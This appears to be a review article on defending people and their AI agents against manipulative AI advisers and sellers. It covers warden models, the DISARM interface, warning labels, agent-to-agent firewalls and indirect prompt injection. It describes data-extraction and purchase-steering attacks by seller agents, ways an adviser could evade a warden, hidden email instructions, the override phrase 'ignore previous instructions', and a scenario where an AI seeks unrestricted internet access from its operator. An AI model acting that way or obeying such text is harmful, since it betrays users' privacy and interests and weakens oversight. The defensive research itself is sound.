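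The investment scenario is more worrying. Participants were supposed to maximise expected return, and the honest broker recommended the fund with the highest. Some participants were already nervous about the worst case, and the warden encouraged that fear and described the broker's focus on returns as possibly manipulative. A warden that reinforces its user's fears may be very convincing when it's wrong.

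Participants had no easy way to tell good notes from bad ones. On average, they rated the warden 3.9 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for reliability and competence. These ratings suggest that people would heed a warden's useful warnings, but also its false alarms.

### 16,212 simulated conversations

Wachowiak and colleagues also built COAX-Bench, a set of 14 scenarios in which an AI model plays the person who has to decide. In one, a sales representative pushes a charity to buy a premium subscription it doesn't need. In another, an AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. They ran 16,212 of these conversations with models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini.

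In the main comparison, the strongest model in each family played the hostile adviser and the weakest played its target. The adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also reduced honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human study.

Even wardens less capable than the adviser reduced its success rate. A strong warden, using the same model as the adviser, cut the rate to 10.8%, a mid-range warden to 12.8%, and a weak one to 13.5%. The weak warden used the same model as the target, so the target probably could have noticed much of the manipulation but didn't while handling the conversation.

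If so, telling the target to be suspicious should help too. The researchers tested a sceptical prompt that told the target to look out for flattery, urgency and unverifiable claims, and to ask for evidence or decline. It did about as well as some of the wardens and worse than several others. The prompt is an attractive option for someone whose own AI agent does the shopping, because it doesn't require a second model.

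What the notes said also mattered. The adviser's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could only send a fixed notice that the conversation was risky than when it could explain the problem and recommend something. The researchers haven't repeated this test with people, and they say they don't yet know whether the human participants responded to the advice, to the alerts, or just to the fact that something was watching.

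The simulations aren't a good guide to how people behave. In most of the scenarios that appeared in both studies, the AI targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did when the adviser was hostile. The researchers recommend using COAX-Bench to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are fooled. But the simulations may be the more relevant evidence for a traveller whose AI agent books the room, because they test how AI targets behave.

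The risk levels on the notes were less useful than they look. The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about hostile advisers as about honest ones. But medium-risk notes were 15 percentage points less common with hostile advisers, so a target that received one was, if anything, slightly more likely to be talking to an honest adviser. Dropping the medium-risk notes might reduce the harm from false positives without losing much protection, although some of them may have contained useful advice.

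### Knowing the target's personality didn't help

The researchers also tested whether a hostile adviser does better when it has information about the user. Before the human study, participants filled in a personality questionnaire and answered questions about programming, chatbots and investing. Each participant then talked to one hostile adviser that was given their answers and one that wasn't.

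Knowing the answers made no statistically significant difference in any scenario. The estimates ranged from 20 points better in the board pitch to 19 points worse in hiring, so the study was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The simulations were much larger, and the differences they found were small and also non-significant.

The adviser's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the simulated target's personality, though reading the target's profile did not make advisers more successful. With a warden, the range fell to 9.9–16%, so the most easily persuaded targets benefited most.

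Sellers may still be able to exploit personal data despite this result. A shop would learn less from a short personality questionnaire than from a year of a customer's purchases. The result also concerns only persuasion. In bargaining, a seller that learns a buyer's spending limit can charge that amount.

### When a warden is worth having

A warden helps users who meet hostile counterparts and hurts some who meet honest ones, so its value depends on how common each is. Suppose a share *p* of counterparts are hostile. Using the results of the human study, the warden prevents 35.0 bad decisions per 100 hostile conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If both mistakes cost the user the same, the warden pays when

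35.0*p* > 8.6(1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be greater than 8.6/(35.0 + 8.6), or about 20%. On the simulated figures, the threshold is 14.8/(22.3 + 14.8), or about 40%.

Most honest markets probably have fewer hostile sellers than that. If 5% of counterparts were hostile, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions in every 1,000 conversations and spoil about 82 good ones.

But the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Letting a stranger read all your files could be a disaster, while refusing a legitimate request might only mean pasting in some text. If a bad decision won by a hostile counterpart costs *r* times as much as a spoiled good one, the threshold becomes

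*p* > 8.6/(35.0*r* + 8.6)

| Cost of a bad decision, compared with a spoiled good one | Threshold, human study | Threshold, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% | 57% |
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| Five times as much | 5% | 12% |
| Ten times as much | 2% | 6% |

A user could therefore have the warden check any request for passwords, files or large payments, and leave it off when choosing a restaurant. They could also turn it on only for sellers they have never dealt with, since strangers are probably more likely to be hostile.

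These thresholds are rough. If the two groups were about the same size, each had around 120 honest conversations, and the margin of error on the 8.6 points is probably about 10 points either way. If the true figure were 18 points, the equal-cost threshold would rise from 20% to 34%. If it were zero, the warden would be worth having even if hostile counterparts were very rare. The calculation also leaves out the time users spend reading notes.

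### What DISARM shows the user

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate warning, a chat window called DISARM that labels manipulation as it happens. After the AI's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply names the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social).

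Users can press a "Scan" button for more detail. DISARM then highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may be affecting the user, and describes the hidden incentive it may serve. A separate summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counts the manipulative replies and lists the tactics and incentives so far. This summary addresses persuasion that happens in steps too small to notice one at a time.

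An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. In interviews with 12 people who tried it, the researchers learned that users read the small tags but rarely looked at the panel, which they found overwhelming. The researchers then removed the panel and made everything after the first notice optional.

Before each reply, the manipulative AI had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and DISARM displayed those choices, so it didn't have to detect anything itself. The researchers call this an "oracle" design. They had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when labelling 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. DISARM can't yet work outside the laboratory, because a real sales agent, such as a hotel's, won't disclose its tactics and incentives.

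### What DISARM changed

The main study had 488 participants in the United States. Each chose a topic to ask an AI about, such as managing money, and exchanged at least seven messages with it. The AI was always hostile, and might, for instance, try to nudge someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants had DISARM and the rest had an ordinary chat window.

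The researchers measured belief change with the same before-and-after ratings as *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. The effect was similar across the eight topics.

Some of the change in both groups' ratings may have had nothing to do with the AI. The system offered participants topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer the same question again. This wouldn't explain the 12-point gap between the groups, but it means DISARM may have blocked more than 78% of the AI's actual influence.

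The standard deviation with DISARM was almost 23 points, so some people's views probably still shifted a lot. DISARM kept people closer to their original view, but both groups became about 11 points more confident in their ratings after talking to a manipulator.

The study had no honest AI, so it can't show how DISARM would affect good advice. That leaves no figure to compare with the 8.6 points lost with wardens, and no way to calculate a threshold. The tags came from the AI's own plan, so an honest AI might have produced none, but a version that relied on a classifier would make mistakes.

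DISARM may also reduce people's trust in AI assistants in general. At the end, the researchers told both groups about the manipulation and asked them again about AI assistants. On a seven-point scale, agreement that these assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points among people with DISARM and by 0.06 among the others. That drop might be a healthy correction, or it might make people ignore good advice from an honest assistant.

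### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Smith and colleagues suggest measuring several outcomes separately, including whether users recognise the manipulation, change their beliefs, push back, or leave. They argue that a warning shouldn't count as a success just because the user notices the manipulation, since users may notice it and still follow the advice, or reject the advice without noticing it.

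In its own study, DISARM changed people's opinion of the AI more than their plans to act on its advice. Average trust in the AI's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, while intention to follow at least some of the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Even people without DISARM rated the advice 4.3 out of 7 for bias, slightly above the midpoint, yet their beliefs still moved by 15 points.

The researchers also sorted all 1,927 messages that participants with DISARM sent. About 40% contained no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of what the AI had said, and 24% tried to change how it was responding, for example by asking for other options. Fewer than 5% challenged its motives. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness doesn't always lead to resistance. But two or three of each person's roughly eight messages came before the first notice, so many of the cooperative messages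 may have been sent before any warning. The researchers didn't sort the other group's messages, so it's also unclear how much DISARM increased resistance.

People who put up less resistance moved further towards the AI's goal. The correlation was modest (0.28), and people who already disagreed with the AI may have been more likely to argue with it, so this isn't good evidence that teaching users to argue would protect them.

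Another experiment found that users resisted manipulation without recognising it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) put an animated dog beside a chatbot and had it bark when a classifier detected one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Each warning named the suspected pattern and asked a question to make the user reflect. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation.

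Unprotected participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who got barks they could dismiss. In one case, the chatbot recommended a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than its rival. Half of the unprotected participants chose that hotel, but only 13% of those with dismissible barks did.

Yet the dog didn't make people better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the planned manipulative messages. Those with the dog may have seen no reason to flag a message that it had already barked at. It is harder to explain why they also didn't report significantly more manipulation afterwards than those without it.

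AI Watchdog is closer to a real product than DISARM because it relied on a classifier that made mistakes. In the group with dismissible barks, the dog barked at about 13 of the 28 replies, including about 4 that the researchers hadn't planned to be manipulative. The warnings still helped, but each group had only 30 people. The chatbot also manipulated everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm barking at an honest chatbot would do.

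Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tried making people write a reply to each warning before they could continue. They expected this to work best, but people in this group followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from the rates with no protection or with dismissible barks. The trial therefore gave no evidence that forcing people to think about a warning makes it work better.

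### A sentence before the conversation

Much simpler warnings can also have large effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people in a short paragraph that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The participants then talked to a persuasive AI about politics. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%.

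Also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference. This is surprising, because a screening agent would work hard to discover this kind of fact. The general warning can be given without detecting whether the other AI is hostile.

This is hard for a warden to beat. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden reduced the hostile adviser's success by 54% in relative terms, not much more than the paragraph reduced political persuasion. But the first figure measures decisions and the second measures attitudes, so they don't show which method works better. A trial that gave one group a warden and another group the paragraph could settle this.

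One weakness of the paragraph is that people would see it even when the AI was honest. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether people became less willing to learn from an honest AI. A good warden could stay silent when the AI is honest.

The effect of a warning depends on what it tells users about the AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the content as AI-generated. When the label also disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and quoted its instructions, the change fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information.

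Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they're talking to an AI. On this evidence, that rule won't do much to protect users from persuasion. A rule that made sellers disclose their agents' instructions might, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it would depend on sellers being honest.

### Warnings that don't work

People may be harder to protect from AI persuasion when shopping than in politics. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a real e-book with the help of an AI. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and in some groups the AI tried to persuade people to pick one. It succeeded 61.2% of the time. When the researchers warned people in advance and marked the promoted books as "Sponsored", it still succeeded 55.5% of the time, and the difference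 was not statistically significant.

These shoppers may have had little reason to resist. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others, and a shopper who liked the sound of one lost little by choosing it. In the warden study, the hostile adviser's option was always a bad one. A warning probably has more effect when the user also learns from it what they stand to lose.

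Flattery is another difficult case. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real personal conflict. The AI took their side whatever they had done, and a banner warned some of them that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. People who saw the banner trusted the AI less than those who didn't, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends.

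DISARM's participants also lost trust in the AI, but their beliefs moved much less. One possible reason is that users can argue with an AI that pushes a conclusion they don't like, but few people want to argue with one that agrees with them. The form of the warning may also matter, since Ibrahim and colleagues' banner stayed the same throughout the conversation, while DISARM pointed to particular phrases.

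This suggests that warning a shopper about a seller's flattery might not help much. Once warned, the traveller can easily question the hotel's remark that similar guests usually upgrade, but a compliment on their excellent taste may still influence them.

### When a warning makes it feel safe to stay

Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like DISARM could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts users to manipulation but also implies that they are protected and can safely keep talking. A traveller might spend an hour with a pushy sales agent that they would otherwise have left after five minutes. Even if the warnings halved the effect of each message, three times as many messages could leave the traveller worse off.

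Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar concern about "a false sense of protection". Their participants thought less of the AI after seeing the warning, and their lower opinion might easily have convinced them that the AI hadn't influenced them.

DISARM's trial couldn't test whether people stay too long, because everyone had to send at least seven messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could stop after two rounds. Those who knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, and spent more time in the conversation. They changed their minds less overall despite staying longer, and they reported more counterarguing, so they may have stayed to disagree.

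Leaving is often the best protection when other sellers are available. The buyer who walked away from The Art of the Deal in the MIT competition didn't have to resist anything else it said. Smith and colleagues suggest that, besides warning users, interfaces should offer them a way out, such as starting a new conversation, switching to another agent or consulting a source other than AI. For the traveller, a button that gets prices from three other hotels might be the most useful.

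Warnings might also lose their effect with repetition. Participants in all these trials saw the warnings in a single session, when they were still new. Users who stopped reading warnings after too many false alarms would no longer be harmed by false alarms, but they would also lose the protection.

### A counterpart that knows about the warden

Neither LLM Wardens nor DISARM tested a counterpart that knows it is being watched and changes its behaviour. In LLM Wardens, the hostile adviser's instructions didn't mention a warden, and the adviser never saw the warden's notes. DISARM's manipulative AI had to supply an accurate plan before every reply, but a real seller that knew its customers used such a tool would have good reason to supply a false plan. Both trials also assumed that the warden was on the user's side, which may not be true if someone with a stake in the sale provides it.

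An adviser could try to evade a warden by avoiding the tactics the warden looks for and relying on true but selective facts. It could tell the user in advance that security tools are overcautious and will probably object to its advice. It could also set off false alarms early on, so that the user stops paying attention before the real attempt at persuasion. A company could test thousands of approaches against a copy of the warden and keep those that draw the fewest notes.

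There is some evidence that an AI persuades less effectively when it hides its persuasion. In one version of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the AI to conceal its persuasion from the shopper. Shoppers' accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. A warden might therefore protect users even if it detects nothing, because a seller that tries to avoid detection has to persuade less forcefully.

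The protection would only be partial. Even the AI that concealed its intent sold far more sponsored books than ordinary search results did (22.4%). It was also hiding its intent from people, who are not very good at spotting persuasion, and it relied only on its instructions. A model trained against a particular warden might not lose as many sales by hiding its intent.

Even an adviser that adapted well would find some of the warden's notes hard to avoid. It can stop using guilt and flattery, but to read someone's personal files it must ask for access. To sell a bad fund, it has to name the fund, and the participant can then work out the expected value. Getting someone to hire the weaker candidate is easier, because the adviser never has to say anything that an honest adviser wouldn't.

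## A firewall between a user's agent and a travel seller's agent

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025; latest version June 2026) removes the manipulative message, whereas LLM Wardens and DISARM warned the user about it and relied on them to resist it. The first firewall turns whatever a seller's agent writes into a form with fixed fields. The user's agent reads only the form, so it doesn't have to work out whether the seller is honest. A second firewall limits what the user's agent knows about the user, and therefore what it can give away. Sahar Abdelnabi did part of the work at Microsoft.

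### Planning a trip with an outside agent

The researchers tested the firewalls on a benchmark from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025). In one version, an AI assistant plans a trip for a fictional traveller. It can search the traveller's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records, send emails, and cancel appointments. An outside travel agent, also an AI, has a database of hotels, flights and activities. The two exchange messages in ordinary language until the assistant produces a plan. Other versions involve buying a home and choosing insurance.

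The seller's agent helps with the trip while also pursuing a hidden goal. The benchmark has 864 such attacks. In 611, the seller's agent tries to extract private information, and in the other 253 it tries to get the user's assistant to act against the user, most often by buying something more expensive. The attacks are worded like ordinary business requests. In one, the seller's agent says the diving company needs a "medical compatibility check" and asks for the traveller's prescriptions. Without a firewall, GPT-5, acting as the user's assistant, sent a list that included an antidepressant and its dosage.

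The firewalls have three aims. Privacy means that the travel agent learns only what the booking requires, in no more detail than necessary. Integrity, which the researchers call security, means that the travel agent can't get the assistant to break the user's constraints or misuse its tools. The assistant must also remain useful, so it can't just refuse to talk to a selfish travel agent that has the rooms the traveller needs.

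### Turning a message into a form

The first firewall, the Language Converter, uses an AI model to read the travel agent's message along with a list of permitted fields, and to fill in the ones it can. Each field accepts only certain values, and none accepts general remarks. A price must be a number, a star rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and a room type must be "standard", "superior", "deluxe", "suite" or "other".

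A program with no AI in it then deletes any field that isn't on the list and any value that the field doesn't allow. The travel agent might trick the AI model in the first step, but it could gain at most a false entry in a permitted field, such as a wrong price, which it could have quoted anyway.

The program handles names separately because nobody can list every hotel in advance. It replaces each name with a label such as "hotel_1" and restores the real name when the assistant replies. If a seller names its hotel "ignore previous instructions", the assistant receives only "hotel_3".

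Claude Sonnet 4 produced the list of fields by reading logs of honest conversations and noting what kinds of information the two sides exchanged. The researchers left out hostile conversations because they might have added fields that only an attacker needs, such as the contact details of the user's employer. The lists have 112 to 217 fields, depending on the domain.

Suppose the hotel in the earlier example offers a standard room at $140 a night for 15 to 17 March. It adds that only two are left, that similar guests usually upgrade to the river view for another $45, and that it needs the traveller's passport number to hold the room. The table shows what would probably reach the traveller's agent, based on the excerpt of 15 travel fields that Abdelnabi and colleagues published.

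| Part of the hotel's reply | What the traveller's agent receives |
|---|---|
| The hotel's name | hotel_1 |
| The dates | 15 March to 17 March |
| Standard room at $140 | Room type: standard. Price: 140. Currency: USD |
| "Only two are left" | Nothing |
| Similar guests usually upgrade | Nothing |
| River view for another $45 | Room type: other. Price: 185. Currency: USD |
| Request for a passport number | Nothing |

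The firewall removes the sales talk but leaves the upgrade as a second, more expensive room. It also removes the fact that this room has a river view, so the agent has no reason to pay the extra $45, even if the traveller would love the view. If only two standard rooms really are left, the firewall removes that fact too.

The full protocol might have fields for some of this. A designer could add one for the number of rooms left, which would let an honest hotel enter "2", but a hotel with forty empty rooms could enter the same number.

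The researchers' worked example shows similar losses. A travel agent recommends two Berlin hotels, mentions that one has a great spa, and asks who the traveller works for, saying that many companies have corporate rates that save 15–20%. The converter removes the spa, the question and the discount. The question is a plausible way to extract private information, but the discount might be real, and it would save €22 to €29 a night on the €145 hotel.

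The converter also added information in that example. The travel agent said that breakfast was included at the first hotel and didn't mention it for the second, but the assistant's form has "yes" for both. The checking program can't catch this error, because it catches only errors that break the format and "yes" is a permitted answer. This contradicts Abdelnabi and colleagues' claim that the program catches any error the AI model makes in the first step.

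### Limiting what the assistant knows

The second firewall, called Data Abstraction, stands between the assistant and the user's records. When the assistant looks something up, another AI model rewrites the result before the assistant reads it. This model receives only the raw records and a set of rules, not the travel agent's messages or the assistant's question, so the travel agent can't persuade it to disclose more.

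In the published example, a father's name, age and job and the names and ages of his family become "two adults, two children", with a note that one child is a teenager. A street address becomes "Paris area". The dates of his medical checkups become dates when he isn't available. Passport details don't get through, so the traveller's agent would have had no passport number to send even if the converter had let the hotel's request through.

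Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these rules too, but this time it read hostile conversations as well as honest ones. The researchers expected rules based only on honest conversations to allow too much, and rules based only on hostile ones to block facts the task requires.

An earlier defence, AirGapAgent, either passes a piece of information in full or blocks it, depending on whether it is relevant to the task. That works badly for facts like an address, which is relevant to a trip but rarely needed in full by a travel agent. In a comparison using GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the researchers' adaptation of AirGapAgent and 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls.

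No program checks the rewritten records, and the AI model can get them wrong. In one published example, a user paid €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, a total of €320. The firewall summarised this as a "moderate range" of €100–200, and the assistant passed that range on to the insurance seller.

Vague facts can also identify someone when a seller combines them. There may be only one family in a small town with a strawberry allergy, a wheelchair user and two children of the right ages. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their firewall doesn't solve it because it has no formal way to measure what the facts reveal together. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in agents that schedule meetings without such a firewall. Several agents each asked a professor's agent about one weekday. Each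 request looked reasonable on its own, but an adversary could combine the answers to work out the professor's whole week.

Two other studies suggest that vagueness can backfire. In *AgentSocialBench* (2026), agents given approved vague phrases for private facts alluded to things they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that an evasive reply tends to prompt more pointed questions. The converter should help with these questions, because they reach the assistant only if the form has a field for them.

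The travel rules let through the user's trip budget in full. A seller that knows the budget can set its price just below it, as in the lamp example.

Even a rule that hides the budget may not keep it from the seller's agent. In one house-buying example, the firewall replaced a budget of $450,000 with "mid-range budget", yet the assistant told the seller's agent to look for homes between $400,000 and $450,000. It presumably took the figure from the user's own request, which the firewall doesn't rewrite. The benchmark counted this conversation as a success because the assistant had refused a house at $485,000.

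### Results with and without the firewalls

The table gives the results for travel planning, first without firewalls and then with both firewalls. Plan rating measures how well the chosen options suit the user, and completeness is the share of required parts, such as transport and accommodation, that the plan covers. Both measures come from the privacy tests.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan rating | Completeness |
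|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% | 55.3% → 3.3% | 8.07 → 8.42 | 96.6% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 9.2% | 32.6% → 2.3% | 7.77 → 7.73 | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% → 7.3% | 4.4% → 1.1% | 8.12 → 8.45 | 95.2% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 1.2% | 7.19 → 7.93 | 83.1% → 96.2% |

These are large improvements, and they bring four very different models to about the same level. The gaps between the models without firewalls are harder to interpret because each model played both the assistant and the travel agent. GPT-5 may have leaked so much partly because it was also a skilful attacker.

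The results are a little weaker when averaged over all three domains. With firewalls, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked private data in 16.8% of privacy attacks, compared with 72.9% without them. GPT-5's rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2%, but the completeness of its plans also fell, from 96.6% to 91.5%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested each firewall separately with GPT-5 on travel planning. The converter alone cut the success rate of security attacks to 1.1%, so adding the abstraction firewall made no measurable difference. For privacy attacks, the converter alone cut the success rate from 88.5% to 20.7%, and the abstraction firewall alone cut it to 29.3%. Filtering incoming messages also protected outgoing data because most leaks began with a plausible request, which the converter can remove before it reaches the assistant.

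The plans often got better, which the researchers attribute to the assistant having fewer distractions. However, their tables report plan quality only for conversations with an attacker. Part of the improvement may come from blocking the attack, and with an honest travel agent there would be no attack to block. Like DISARM's trial, this one doesn't show how much the protection hurts a user whose counterpart is honest.

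The scoring also misses some harm. With the firewalls on, GPT-5 never received the request for prescriptions, and it then told the travel agent that the user had no medical requirements that would affect the activities. The benchmark recorded this as a success because no private data leaked. But GPT-5 had no basis for that assurance, and a diving company may have a safety reason to ask about medication.

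A user is unlikely to notice when an agent has leaked something. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a later design that checks disclosures before the agent acts, and reports that most leaks happen on steps where the agent completes its task. A traveller could therefore get the right room without learning what the agent had leaked to the hotel.

### Lies that fit the form

The converter removes persuasive language, but a seller can still put false information in the permitted fields. For example, it can list a two-star hotel as five-star, and the checking program will accept the entry because 5 is a valid star rating.

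That lie could be very effective. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 simulated shopping choices and found that ratings and prices swayed the models far more than they sway people. Ratings had the largest effect on o4-mini, whose choices shifted 81 percentage points towards the higher-rated product.

Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that their firewall may make this problem worse, because a fake offer without sales talk gives the assistant fewer reasons to be suspicious. They regard false data as an old kind of fraud, which markets already handle with reviews, booking confirmations and legal liability. That's reasonable for a large booking site, but a traveller dealing with an unknown seller may have none of these protections.

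They suggest checking numbers against trusted sources and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. The firewall would have to check the numbers itself, since the assistant can't look up "hotel_1" on another booking site. The assistant also can't tell whether "hotel_1" is the hotel where the traveller had a miserable stay last year.

A seller can also steer the assistant using only true entries. About three quarters of the security attacks that got past both firewalls were attempts to change what the assistant bought, mostly in the insurance domain. The seller's agent proposed real add-ons that the user didn't need. The form removed the sales pitch but let the add-on through because it was a legitimate product. The firewall can't determine whether a particular user wants an add-on, so the assistant has to make that judgement.

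Conversion also preserves the order of the options, so the position effects that Allouah and colleagues found could still sway the assistant. A seller could also add a decoy, an option that nobody should choose but that makes another look better. For example, a hotel might list a smaller room at $190 to make the $185 room look like a bargain. Decoys require no persuasive text, and *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites evidence that language models are susceptible to them.

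Proving who sent a message doesn't prove that the message is true. *PCM* (2026), which proposes that agents attach evidence to their claims, tested existing checks on messages about matters such as software tests and approvals. Checking the sending agent's signed identity card caught none of the lies, because the lying agents used their real identities. A receiver that combined three other checks still accepted 51.3% of the lies and rejected 16 honest messages.

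Some false claims come from agents that aren't lying. In one of Chugh and colleagues' experiments, an agent's owner falsely told it that another person's appointment had been cancelled. The agent passed this on as fact, and the other person's agent often deleted or moved the real appointment without checking. This happened in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4. It was less common when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers had refined the attack using GPT-5.4.

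A form with a field for cancellations would have let that claim through. Chugh and colleagues therefore propose a firewall that also checks whether the sender has the authority to make the claim. A hotel could cancel its own booking, for instance, but it couldn't tell the traveller's agent that the flight had been cancelled. They accept that an agent can't judge another agent's sincerity, and want agents to keep signed records of their conversations so that someone can investigate afterwards.

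### Good offers that don't fit

An honest hotel might offer a free third night, or a discount for arriving after 10 p.m. If the form has no field for such an offer, neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent learns about it. The benchmark can't measure this loss well because it rates plans against a fixed list of options.

The firewall could save the original messages for the traveller to read before paying. But reading them would take time and expose the traveller to the sales talk the firewall had filtered out.

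Liang and Xu found that bargaining agents limited to numbers reached slightly fewer deals and captured less of the available profit than agents allowed to use free text. The limited agents still reached a deal 96.4% of the time and captured 92.8% of the profit, and the drop in deals was mainly among models below the top tier.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, saw a small improvement instead. They had two Llama models bargain over how to divide two goods, with 30 negotiations in each condition. Every negotiation ended in a deal when the models had to use fixed message formats, compared with about 97% and 93% in free text. The deals made with fixed formats also captured somewhat more of the possible value, especially with the larger model.

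Many agents may not make good use of the extra information anyway. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them got less value when the other side's language contained useful clues. None of these studies involved offers the designers hadn't anticipated, where a fixed form is likely to do the most damage.

### Someone has to write the rules

The learned rules worked nearly as well for new users. Claude Sonnet 4 learned the travel rules from two of the four fictional travellers. GPT-5 leaked data in 6.4% of attacks on those two and 9.1% of attacks on the other two. In a small test with less training data, at most one attack in twelve succeeded.

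Real users may be harder to protect. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the rules, also generated most of the test, including the fictional users, their records and the attacks, though the researchers checked and refined its work. Actual travellers and hotels will differ from its examples in ways that nobody has measured.

A company could learn the firewall's rules from customer service transcripts, but Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that transcripts show what people disclosed, not what they would have wanted to disclose on reflection. They recommend that people review and correct the rules over time. The firewall also needs new rules for each domain, because an allergy matters to a travel agent but not to someone selling a house.

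Agents can already exchange forms. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) examined nine protocols. Seven of them let agents communicate with each other, and all seven can carry structured data as well as free text. Most of the nine lacked privacy safeguards, so a firewall would have to supply them.

Forms suit hotel bookings because most of what matters fits into a limited number of fields. They would work much less well for open-ended tasks. If a user's agent is discussing a kitchen design with a builder's agent, much of the useful information is in free text, and replacing it with labels would leave the user's agent with little to discuss.

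## Hidden instructions in what an agent reads, and how deployed agents are protected

A form with fixed fields keeps out both injected instructions and sales talk, because it has no field for them. An agent that browses the web or sorts someone's email can't work from such a form, since it has to read whatever strangers have written. The companies that sell these agents have built other defences against indirect prompt injection, some of which also help against ordinary persuasion.

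### Why a stranger's text can become an order

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When a traveller asks an agent to compare two hotels, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the traveller's request and the text of both hotels' websites. Markers show where each part begins, and some developers train their models to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions over website text. But the model learns this priority only from examples, and may still treat a sentence on a hotel's page as an instruction.

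This lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data makes the attack possible, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in 2023. Abdelnabi later worked on the firewalls for travel planning.

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it reads, because some are legitimate. Hotel websites, for example, have instructions to enter the dates of a stay or to email reception about a late arrival. If an agent ignored the instruction about late arrivals, its user might be locked out. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers try to write instructions that seem to do so.

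Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that instructs an agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, it reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

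Early injections were often direct commands. Someone could put one in a Wikipedia article, and an AI that read the article would often obey. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become better at resisting such commands, and that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people.

In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company's restructuring. One of its tasks involved sending an employee's details to a purported compliance system, and the email claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to do this. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

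A filter could recognise that email as an attack only if it knew whether the sender had that authority and whether the compliance system existed. OpenAI argues that filters which classify incoming text as malicious or harmless don't usually catch such well-developed attacks, because doing so is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A screening agent has the same difficulty when it reads a claim such as "only two are left".

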